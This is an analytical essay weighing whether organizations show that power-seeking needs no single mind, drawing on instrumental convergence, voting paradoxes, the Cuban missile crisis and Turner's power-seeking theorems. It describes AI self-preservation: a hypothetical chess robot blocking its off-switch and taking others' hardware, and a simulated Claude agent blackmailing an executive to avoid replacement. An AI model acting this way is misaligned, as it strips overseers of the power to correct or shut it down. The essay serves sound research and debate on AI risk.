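# Corporations, bureaucracies and states as evidence that power-seeking does not require a single mind

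## The objection about human-like agents and the reply from organizations

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a capable enough AI system would try to gain power, whatever it was built to do. Power here means the range of outcomes a system can bring about, through money, staff, authority or force. A standard objection is that anyone who expects this tacitly assumes the machine would be like a person, with one mind, one set of wishes and a fear of death.

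One reply to the objection draws on organizations, which are lasting bodies of people with roles and rules. Companies, government agencies and states have no single mind, yet many of them accumulate resources, resist attempts to close them and extend their influence. If they can gather power without one mind at the centre, then perhaps an AI system could too. The reply is rather hard to assess because it combines a modest claim about what can happen with much bigger claims about what usually happens and about machines.

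### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008 and is usually cited under that year. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained the idea with a chess-playing robot.

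The robot picks whichever actions lead to the most good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so actions that keep it running score higher by its own measure than actions that let someone reach the switch. A robot that can work this out has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody programmed it to want to live. It also has a reason to acquire more computing hardware, regardless of who owns it now, because more hardware means better chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument about the switch to a single conditional and reported that a nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

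In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more carefully and gave it its usual name, instrumental convergence. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom argues that certain means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

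The hedges in that statement matter because survival is useful to an agent only if its goal extends into the future and it could advance that goal by still existing. Acquiring resources can use up more than it gains, and Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to expand or that faces rivals of similar strength. Most organizations are in that position, so the thesis does not predict that every firm or ministry will grow without limit. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any urge to file them.

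Neither version of the argument involves fear or ambition, but Omohundro's does depend on the agent being unified. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such faults until they behaved like the rational agents of economics, each with one numerical ranking of outcomes. Such a system is a unified agent, meaning that its choices all serve one consistent set of goals and beliefs. Bostrom is less sure of the pressure towards consistency, because an agent that never meets anyone out to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them. Many governments fit Omohundro's remark in the talk that when a system has many parts, conflict between parts that are each rational often makes the whole irrational.

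### The charge of anthropomorphism

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that when people hear a program has a "goal", they assume without noticing that it is the kind of goal an animal has. He makes this case in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts after they decide to disconnect it. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* gives the argument in full. Until recently, Boudry argues, the only goal-directed things anyone had met were products of natural selection. Because a dead animal has no more offspring, evolution made staying alive a condition of nearly everything else animals pursue, in almost every setting.

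Boudry's counterexample is the chess engine, which picks the moves most likely to win but does not resist being shut down one move before mate. Its goal covers only one game, or even one move. Boudry sees no reason why later systems must be different in kind, since designers can give them goals that apply only while they are running and are subject to further instructions. He also discusses a simulation in which the language model Claude played an e-mail agent at a fictional company and threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive called off its replacement. Boudry attributes this to role-play, arguing that the prompt all but spelled out blackmail and the model continued the story. He grants one exception. If AI systems competed and reproduced with no human choosing among them, he would expect the survivors to resist being switched off.

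The chess engine is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a will to live. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because his condition about future-directed goals already excludes the engine. Bostrom even opens with a section called "Avoiding anthropomorphism", where one sample AI cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. So both men reject borrowed human motives, but they differ over whether people will end up with systems whose goals persist across time and context. Boudry doubts it because developers select for obedience, much as breeders of domestic animals do, and because building a machine that resists its own maker would be foolish. The comparison with breeding is some evidence for his view. The foolishness of building such a machine is a good reason for designers not to do it, but only weak evidence that they won't.

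Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a broader objection. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a human's) an illusion that distorts policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), which announced an earlier version, lists anthropomorphism among three connected fallacies behind scenarios of human extinction. Another is the idea that a machine could have general intelligence. Someone who agrees that this is a fallacy will see little relevance in how companies behave, since there would be no powerful general machine to compare them with.

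"Anthropomorphism" covers two complaints. The first is that people assume machines will have the cravings of evolved animals. The second is that people assume an agent is a single chooser with one consistent set of aims, when it may be a patchwork. Boudry mostly makes the first complaint, though he touches on the second when he calls current AI agents a "hot mess" and often incoherent. Organizations bear directly on the second complaint, but they are much weaker evidence against the first because they are made up of people, who are themselves evolved animals. For example, a ministry may fight for its budget partly because its minister enjoys having a large one.

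### The reply in steps

With its hidden steps filled in, the reply from organizations looks like this:

1. An organization is not a unified agent. Its decisions come out of many people who want different things and know different things.
2. Some organizations nonetheless gather resources, resist closure and extend their influence.
3. Therefore a system can accumulate power without a single mind.
4. Organizations with very different final goals usually accumulate power, and they do so because power serves those goals.
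5. What makes organizations accumulate power would also operate in AI systems, even ones without human members or legal limits.
6. Therefore AI systems would usually accumulate power, whether or not there was a single mind inside them.

Step 3 is the *possibility claim*, step 4 is the *tendency claim* and step 5 is the *transfer claim*. Only the possibility claim follows from the familiar facts about companies and states. It is easy to establish that claim and then wrongly treat the conclusion in step 6 as established too.

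One well-documented case would be enough to show that power-seeking is possible without a unified agent. A company run by its founder's personal command would be a poor example, because a sceptic can answer that the founder sought the power and the company was a tool. A better example would be an agency whose budget and authority grew even though its branches disagreed about its purpose. One example, however good, would not show how common such cases are. It would refute only the view that power-seeking is impossible without a unified agent, which is a stronger position than Boudry's.

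Testing the tendency claim requires counts from a population that nobody picked for its success. The organizations that come to mind in this debate, such as the East India Company and Google, do so because they grew. A fair sample would include the chess clubs, corner shops and temporary commissions that stayed small or closed on schedule. The word "because" in the claim needs separate evidence, since growth can have different causes. A charity might expand because more money lets it do more for its cause, or because its managers earn higher salaries in a bigger charity. It is also possible that nobody in it aimed at growth, and that the charities that happened to raise less money have disappeared. This last process is selection, a change in a population that occurs because some members survive or spread more than others. All three processes could produce identical year-end accounts, but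 only growth for the sake of the cause counts as instrumental convergence.

The transfer claim depends on which of those histories is right. If managers' pay explains most growth, the growth of charities is poor evidence about AI, because software components draw no salary. If organizations grow because every department's plans, however different, require money, something similar could happen among AI programs whose plans all require computing time. Good evidence would therefore have to isolate a process in organizations, show that it does not depend on human ambition, and identify the same process in AI systems. Human members complicate the inference in another way, because they not only supply ambition but also refuse orders, leak documents and resign.

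### Wiener's machines of flesh and blood

The comparison is much older than this argument. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, it hardly matters that the raw material is human. He called bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". Seth Lloyd (2019), in *Possible Minds*, calls the book remarkably prescient and also remarkably wrong.

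Wiener worried about handing decisions to such machines without examining the principles on which they work. His concern was literal-mindedness, and he compared the result to the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the passage on organizations, Wiener did not say that they seek resources or resist closure. A few pages earlier, discussing a friar's idea of a machine that would govern a state, he denied that the machine might take control by itself and warned that some group of people would use it to control everyone else. He also called the genie that stands for a whole corporation a "unifying figure of speech", so he knew that the single mind was a manner of speaking.

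### Hillis on goals that nobody controls

The inventor and computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, in *The First Machine Intelligences*, credits Wiener with seeing that corporations and bureaus were the first intelligent machines. Hillis goes much further than Wiener, holding that organizations have "true goals", often contradictory, in the sense that the goals direct what the organization does. Hillis (2015) had already written in *I Think, Therefore AI* that governments, corporations and charities "have developed goals of their own", which never quite match what their designers intended. He added that these organizations still serve people, imperfectly, and that the world could not feed itself without them.

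Founders, shareholders, employees and customers all influence a corporation, but Hillis (2019) argues in the talk *Emergences* that none of them controls it. He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. A large company can be in vastly more states than one person can, so he concludes that no one person controls it. But the law only rules out steering a company in every detail. Stopping a company takes far less control, and a judge can dissolve one without understanding most of how it works.

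Hillis also describes a loop in which corporations use their skill at gathering resources to gain power, then use that power to get better computers and more influence, which bring in more resources. He gives the example of corporations tracking the details of bills in Congress on a scale that no individual can match. Information technology strengthens the loop because it holds large companies together. A clerk could once ignore a policy that seemed unkind or pointless, but now the software often prevents this.

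The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was also in the room, replied that the historian David Runciman had already made this argument about corporations and states, and that ordinary people had become healthier and better able to achieve their own aims during the period in question. She asked what was new since Josiah Wedgwood's factories in the 1780s. Lloyd answered that life expectancy, nutrition and height in England had all declined between 1730 and 1850. Gopnik objected to the idea that corporate goals must conflict with human ones. She accepted that corporations and states tend to be powerful and to have goals separate from those of individuals, which is most of what the possibility claim requires.

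The political scientist Robert Axelrod said that a small restaurant has two goals, to make money for its owners and to survive, while a huge chain will often also try to control its surroundings by advertising and shaping regulation. If Axelrod is right, the tendency to seek wider influence is found in big organizations rather than in organizations in general, and most organizations are small. Neither he nor Hillis gave figures on how often it happens, and Hillis's examples, companies like Google and Facebook, are very unrepresentative of organizations in general.

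### Chiang, Alexander and what a resemblance can prove

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) took nearly the same view of corporations but reached the opposite conclusion. Elon Musk had described a strawberry-picking AI that improves itself until it covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology companies already grow exponentially and crush their competitors without considering whether they should. He conceded that corporations do not run themselves and that the people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but said capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists had mistaken their own way of doing business for a fact about intelligent machines, and that the thing to worry about was the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

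The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that companies resemble future AI systems, since both are optimizers, but denied that the resemblance supports Chiang's conclusion. He compared the argument to saying that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will therefore ever build one. A fusion plant resembles a star because both use the same mechanism, and that mechanism works in stars, so if anything the resemblance suggests that a plant can be built. Alexander added that a story about projection can be invented for any theory, and gave the mock example that physicists came to believe in black holes because Einstein was a superstar who drew resources away from the humanities.

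Several readers objected in the comments that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That is true of much of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that fears about AI, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and he attributed them to technologists' inability to imagine moderation. It was fair for Alexander to answer that claim, since the source of a fear doesn't determine whether it is correct.

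The same standard applies to people who cite corporations as a reason to expect power-seeking from AI. Physicists can write down the reaction that stars and fusion plants share. The closest Alexander's post comes to a shared mechanism for companies and AI systems is its Facebook example, in which all the staff know that people value offline friendships but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This explains how an organization can ignore what its members know, but it doesn't yet explain why an organization, or a system with no employees, would gather power.

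## In what sense an organization lacks a single mind

The value of organizations as evidence about AI depends on how disunited they are. Omohundro's version of instrumental convergence concerns unified agents, and a group of people could in principle form one without sharing a brain. Most people will grant that a company has no single mind because it has no brain of its own, but the argument about AI needs the more specific claim that it is not a unified agent.

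The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described what it would mean for a nation to act as one person. It would have one set of goals (equivalent to a single numerical score for every outcome), one list of options, and one estimate of what each option would lead to. More generally, a unified organization has consistent preferences, which form a ranking without circles; consistent beliefs, which could all be true together; and one place of decision, a person or committee whose choice settles what the whole organization does.

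A system can have one of these properties without the others. An absolute monarch may make conflicting choices, such as ordering an expensive war on Monday and lowering taxes on Tuesday. Two law partners may act in perfect harmony without ever consulting each other. The properties also vary by degree. Coherence, for example, is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, and an organization can be very coherent in one area and barely coherent in another.

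### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose a port authority comes into some money, and its board consists of three factions of equal size. The board can build a new terminal (A), cut harbour fees (B) or pay off debt (C), and the factions rank the options like this:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | A | B | C |
| Shippers | B | C | A |
| Treasurers | C | A | B |

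The builders and treasurers outvote the shippers to choose A over B. The builders and shippers then choose B over C. A board with consistent preferences would therefore choose A over C, but the shippers and treasurers choose C. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although no member's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

The board is now like Omohundro's driver, who wastes fuel going from city to city. Suppose it has chosen C, and each change of plan costs £10,000 in fees. If everyone involved considers that a small sum, one majority will pay to move from C to B, another from B to A, and a third from A back to C. The authority will then have spent £30,000 to return to its original plan.

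Real boards seldom do this, because they vote on things in a fixed order and don't reopen what they have decided. If this board votes between A and B and then between the winner and C, it ends up with C. Whichever option is left out of the first vote will win, so a chair who sets the order can choose the result. The rule makes the decision final, but the board still has no consistent ranking of the options. Someone who read the minutes and concluded that the authority cared most about its debt would be mistaken, since two thirds of the board would rather have cut the fees.

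Cycles also require particular mixtures of opinions. If each of three factions picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18, would produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur when the options lie along a line, such as budgets from small to large, and each faction likes an option less the further it is from that faction's favourite. The middle faction's favourite then beats every other option. So a board that can't rank its purposes may still have a settled view about how much money it wants.

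### Consistent people and inconsistent verdicts

Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise in order to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three workers judge as follows:

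| Worker | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker has reasoned correctly, and all of them oppose the sacrifice. But if the chair holds a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up a pay rise that every worker wants to keep. If the chair follows the vote in the last column instead, the workers keep their money, but the company is on record as accepting every condition for the sacrifice while refusing to make it. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalizes a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts with several judges.

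Pettit argues that even if a group votes only on what to do, and never on reasons, the problem returns as its decisions accumulate. A political party might vote in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending and in September for more spending on everything else. One member wants a bigger army at the expense of other services, another wants the reverse, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member has a workable budget, but the three majority votes together produce one that doesn't balance without borrowing.

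Other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List proved that, on connected questions like these, no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments while meeting three modest-looking conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every question by the same method, using only the members' opinions on that question. Groups that want consistency must give up one of these conditions. Courts and committees usually give up the last, by letting their answers to some questions dictate their answers to others.

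### Conflicts that a firm never quite settles

Voting puzzles show what could happen in an idealized committee. Richard Cyert and James March were more interested in what managers do. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described the business firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who join for different reasons and keep bargaining over what the firm should do. In their account, the bargaining produces a collection of targets, such as a minimum profit and a certain level of sales, but never a ranking of outcomes that everyone shares. Each target keeps somebody satisfied. Cyert and March called this the quasi-resolution of conflict, because the targets are fairly stable but the underlying disagreement remains.

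Firms can operate with conflicting goals partly because they attend to them one at a time. A sales department may want quick delivery of unusual orders while the factory wants long runs of identical goods. Managers favor the sales department one month and the factory the next, and as long as nobody compares the two decisions, nobody has to say which goal matters more. It also helps that the targets are minimums, because a firm can often achieve enough profit and enough sales even when it could not maximize both.

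Allison acknowledges that he draws heavily on Cyert and March, and he applies their picture to government. He lists eight results that US Air Force officers felt bound to avoid, including obsolete equipment and a smaller share of the military budget. President John F. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of the total, and the angry response puzzled many civilians in the office of the Secretary of Defense. The anger makes more sense if the factions inside the Air Force had agreed to protect its share.

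### The blockade of Cuba

Allison asks his readers to imagine following a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most people would assume that one player was moving the pieces in order to win, and analysts usually explain what states do in the same way. After several games, an observer might begin to suspect that a loose alliance of organizations was playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move. One of these players might, for example, make a rook the chief guardian of the palace with a move that loses the side a knight and gains it nothing in return. Allison calls the three explanations the rational policy, organizational process and bureaucratic politics models.

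He applies them to October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. A simple explanation treats the government as a single actor that considered six courses of action, from doing nothing to invading, and picked one firm enough to impress Moscow while leaving the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev room to retreat.

The details fit that story less well. On 4 October the committee in charge of spy flights decided to send a plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not happen until 14 October. For part of that time, State Department officials pressed for less risky methods, such as drones, while the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) argued about whose pilots should fly. In the end Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes. Everyone involved had strong reasons to want the photographs quickly,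 but they also had a long-standing dispute over who controlled such flights.

During the Cuban missile crisis, different parts of the US government had different beliefs as well as different responsibilities. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a limited air strike on the missile sites, but dropped the idea largely because the Air Force would not promise success. Air Force planners had never studied a limited strike in detail, because they had classed the missiles as mobile and assumed that only extensive bombing would work. In the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, civilian experts found that the missiles took six days to move and reassemble.

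Even the President's direct orders may not have determined what the Navy did at sea. Kennedy told the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and published accounts said it obeyed. Allison doubts this because a destroyer boarded a freighter at a spot consistent with the original line, though he admits his own version is somewhat speculative. When the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the Navy's chief waved a manual of regulations at him.

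Allison developed these models in a book whose 1999 edition he wrote with Philip Zelikow. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed that edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He thought the book influential but found that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. His criticism counts against the models as a full explanation of the blockade. It matters less for the narrower question of whether the government had one set of beliefs and made its decisions in one place. On that question, the ten-day delay is good evidence against unity, while the story about the blockade line is rather weak evidence.

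Allison chose a case that should have favoured the view of government as a single actor, since a small group was deciding under the threat of nuclear war. Ordinary policy on farming or roads is presumably less unified. But the American government wanted the missiles out of Cuba, chose a sensible means and got them out. Assuming a single purpose predicts its behaviour over the whole crisis quite well, and fails only for particular flights and ships.

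A sceptic can also object that the disunity appears only at some levels of the organization. If the Navy and the Air Force are each unified, then the government is several unified agents competing with each other, and all the power-seeking might come from them. Allison's description of the Air Force partly answers this, because its aims are themselves the product of bargaining. But individual officers are much more plausible as unified agents, and no example made up of people can completely rule out that the power-seeking comes from individuals.

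### Procedures that turn a group into an agent

Pettit uses the discursive dilemma to argue for nearly the opposite view, that some groups are agents in their own right. The philosopher Peter French had argued in 1979 that a corporation's structure of offices and its rules for recognizing a decision as the corporation's own make it an agent distinct from the people who hold the offices. List and Pettit developed the position at length in *Group Agency* (2011).

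Pettit argues that any group pursuing a purpose through discussion builds up a record of judgments, and that sooner or later this record implies an answer to a new question that differs from the majority's. If the group always follows the majority, its actions will conflict. It will then be bad at pursuing its purpose, and it will lose the loyalty of its members and the respect of outsiders. Pettit concludes that groups with a purpose are under enormous pressure to "collectivize reason," which means making their collective judgments consistent, usually by letting past commitments decide new cases.

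A group that does so behaves in the ways that lead people to call something an agent. It gives up beliefs when new evidence contradicts them, draws conclusions from what it already accepts, and acts on its aims. Its views can also differ from those of all its members, as when the worker-owned company accepts a sacrifice that every worker rejects. Pettit therefore sees no good reason to deny that the group has beliefs and intentions of its own. He grants that it is an odd kind of agent, since it perceives only through its members and has opinions only on the narrow range of matters that bear on its purposes.

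The pressure for consistency that Pettit describes is real in some places. Judges have to reconcile a ruling with earlier rulings, and auditors complain when a company's accounts contradict each other. But his claim that an inconsistent party would become a laughing-stock is too confident as a general prediction. Parties have often promised low taxes and generous spending together and won elections. Pettit allows that a group may occasionally live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly. He argues plausibly that a group can't do so generally and still achieve much, but he offers no survey of groups to support this.

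Members can also manipulate the procedure. In the electrocution example, worker A opposes the sacrifice but believes the danger is serious. By voting that the danger is not serious, A changes the majority on that condition and saves the pay rise. The company's judgments are now consistent, but two of its three workers believe one of them is false.

*Accounting for groups* applies the criticism to a real board, using data on how a powerful international regulator reached its judgments. It shows that each condition of List and Pettit's theorem can fail in practice, for reasons that are easy to understand from how individual members behave. The theorem is still mathematically valid, but it is unclear how much it explains about actual boards. The article suggests that there may be several kinds of group agency, which seems a safer view than treating every organization with a purpose as an agent,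 or none of them.

### If unity is what makes organizations successful

Pettit's view is a problem for anyone who cites organizations in the debate about AI. If he is right that groups have to become consistent to achieve much, then the companies and states that gain the most power will tend to be the ones with the strictest procedures, and their success will be a case of unified agents gaining power. If a study of 100 firms found that the 20 that grew fastest all had one clear strategy and a management able to enforce it, while the 80 quarrelsome ones stayed small, it would not be evidence that unity is unnecessary.

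The example would still be useful against critics who say that only something with a single, human-like mind could seek power. They would have to explain how a consistent committee does so with no consciousness or fear of death apart from what its members have. But critics who say that current AI systems are too muddled to seek power can accept everything about the committee, because it is consistent.

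The American government of 1962 is a better answer to that second critic. It was among the most powerful organizations in the world, even though its departments could not agree on who should fly a plane. But it had a president, a common budget and a chain of command that mostly worked. Cases like this suggest that an organization can be powerful with only moderate coherence. They don't support the idea that a system with hardly any coherence could be powerful, because such an organization would probably fall apart before anyone studied it.

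### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made a first attempt to find out whether more capable organizations are more coherent. He suspected that the fear of misaligned AI rests on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent machine would also pursue one goal very consistently. He proposed instead that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

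To test this, he asked four acquaintances to list machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group judged coherence partly by how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function. Sohl-Dickstein didn't reveal his hypothesis to either group, so the raters could not simply confirm it. He then averaged the rankings and compared them.

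Within each category, including organizations, animals and machine learning models, the entities that some people considered smarter were those that other people considered less coherent. If this result is right, more capable organizations are less unified, which eases the difficulty that Pettit's view creates.

Sohl-Dickstein himself calls the experiment a pilot, and there are good reasons not to rely on it heavily. The raters were his friends and colleagues, who all had or were studying for doctorates, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning, and had no particular expertise about institutions. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the term differently. At least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than any individual human, reasoning that organizations consist of humans. People may also see a clever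 actor as incoherent simply because they can't follow its plans, which would lower a shrewd company's coherence score.

He proposes that a better measure for organizations would be the fraction of money or staff time spent on activities unconnected with the mission. He also suggests checking whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of the same intelligence, which would directly test whether coherence helps them last. In work from 2026, researchers measured the incoherence of AI models directly instead of relying on opinions.

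Lower coherence need not mean less danger or less success. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness at reaching an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability that it applies coherently:

effectiveness ≈ capability × coherent fraction

Suppose a small charity has 10 units of capability and applies 80 per cent of them to its cause, giving it an effectiveness of 10 × 0.8 = 8. A large ministry has 100 units but applies only 30 per cent of them coherently, giving it an effectiveness of 100 × 0.3 = 30. The ministry is less than half as coherent as the charity but nearly four times as effective. The charity would be more effective only if the ministry's coherent fraction fell below 8 per cent. In general, effectiveness rises whenever capability grows by a larger factor than the coherent fraction shrinks, so the survey's downward trend can't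 by itself show that smarter organizations, or smarter machines, achieve less.

The formula counts the incoherent remainder as idle, which can overstate the ministry's progress. If 40 of its other 70 units worked directly against the objective, the net effect would be 30 − 40 = −10, and closing the ministry would be better for the objective. Conflict between departments can therefore be much worse than waste. But the formula measures progress towards one objective, not power. Two departments whose policies cancel each other out make no net progress, yet each still employs people, spends a budget and may be asking for a larger one.

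## Whether the formal results on power-seeking assume a unified agent

Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence assumed an agent with one consistent ranking of outcomes, which many organizations lack. Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of the idea mathematically. The best-known theorem requires a unified agent, but a later generalization of it doesn't. This matters because if every proof required a unified agent, the proofs would have little bearing on organizations, and we would need another explanation for why some organizations gather power.

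### Optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether worries about power-seeking AI were just anthropomorphism. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. An agent with an optimal policy is as unified as an agent can be, because all its actions serve a single reward function.

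In their definition, the power of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect an average reward of 1/2. A patient agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, it can expect 3/4.

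Turner and colleagues' main results count reward functions. They start with any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If going right leaves open a copy of every option that going left does, and perhaps more, then going right is better in at least as many shuffled versions as going left, given some conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes. These models usually represent shutdown as a dead end, a state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues proved that when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, most shuffled versions favour ending up somewhere other than any given dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who turns towards a ghost dies at once, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's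 own scoring.

Gaining power is not always the best move. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the weaker position is best two thirds of the time. The stronger position offers one extra destination, but moving to that position is a detour unless the extra destination is the best one. Likewise, a charity that wants to vaccinate one district may do better to start tomorrow than to spend five years becoming a national institution first.

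### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. It assumes instead that the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changing its goal changes which outcome it brings about.

Suppose a government sets up a commission after a flood. The commission can close, or it can continue and either build housing, run clinics or run schools. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Closing has the highest value in six of them, so in the other 18 the commission must continue to reach the best outcome. The table starts from one of the six and swaps closing's value with that of each other outcome in turn.

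| Setting | Close | Housing | Clinics | Schools | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Close |
| Swap closing and housing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Continue |
| Swap closing and clinics | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Continue |
| Swap closing and schools | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Continue |

Each of the six settings that favour closing produces three that favour continuing, and no two of these 18 are the same.

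The general definition follows the same pattern. Call the setting θ, and write p(close | θ) and p(continue | θ) for the probabilities that the decision-maker closes or continues under that setting. The decision-maker is retargetable *n* times over, from closing to continuing, if there are *n* ways of reshuffling the values that meet three conditions whenever p(close | θ) is greater than p(continue | θ):

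- Each reshuffled setting makes continuing more likely than closing.
- Each reshuffled setting is one that the decision-maker could have.
- Two different reshufflings never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that, for any setting, at least *n* times as many of its reshuffled versions then favour continuing as favour closing. For the flood commission, *n* = 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

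Many kinds of decision-maker pass this test without choosing well. A commission that chose among the four outcomes at random would continue three times in four, whatever their values. One that chose at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 would certainly continue in 12 of the 24 assignments and have an even chance of continuing in the other 12. A commission that always picked the worst outcome would continue in 18 of the 24, the same number as one that always picked the best.

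So the theorem doesn't need a unified agent, but it also proves less than the tendency claim requires. That claim is that organizations gather power because power serves their goals. A commission that survives by always choosing what it values least isn't doing that. The theorem counts how often a decision falls within the larger set of outcomes, but doesn't explain why it does.

### Committees and charters

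The definition allows the setting to be a whole committee's wishes rather than one person's, with a voting rule to turn them into a decision. Suppose the flood commission has three commissioners, each of whom votes to continue if their favourite outcome requires it. We keep the pattern of agreement among them fixed and shuffle the four outcomes in all 24 ways. The table shows in how many of the 24 cases the commission continues.

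| Voting rule | All three share a favourite | Three different favourites |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| It continues unless all three vote to close | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| It closes unless all three vote to continue | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

When the commissioners agree, they behave like one person and the rule makes no difference. When they all have different favourites, at most one wants to close the commission. One vote isn't enough under majority rule, so the commission always continues, and disagreement has made it more likely to survive. But if one dissenter can force closure, it closes in 18 of the 24 cases. That rule fails the test for retargetability, but the other two pass.

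This calculation assumes that the commissioners consider only their favourites. A commissioner who wants clinics but would rather close than run schools might vote to close if schools seemed likely to win. The calculation still shows that a committee can meet the condition without a shared ranking. Even a board whose majority preferences form a cycle can meet it, provided the procedure treats every outcome alike, for example by drawing the order of votes by lot.

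A charter can prevent retargeting in two ways. First, it can fix the outcome. If the law dissolves the commission on a set date, the commissioners' wishes make no difference. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker "stubborn" if it always makes the same choice whatever its setting, and they use it as their example of one that isn't retargetable. Second, a charter can limit the purposes a body may pursue. If the body may only build one bridge, the settings under which it would go on to run ferries aren't available, and the second condition in the definition fails. Goal succession, in which an organization adopts a new purpose after achieving or losing its old one, would remove this second kind of limit.

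Ability matters too, because a decision-maker can't be redirected towards something it is unable to do. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the rewards can't send it elsewhere. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm, to be much more retargetable because it discovers far more of the game, and they speculate that impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. Something similar seems likely for organizations. A ministry with lawyers, engineers and accountants can take on many more purposes than an office whose staff can only maintain a cemetery.

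### Money pumps and committees with vetoes

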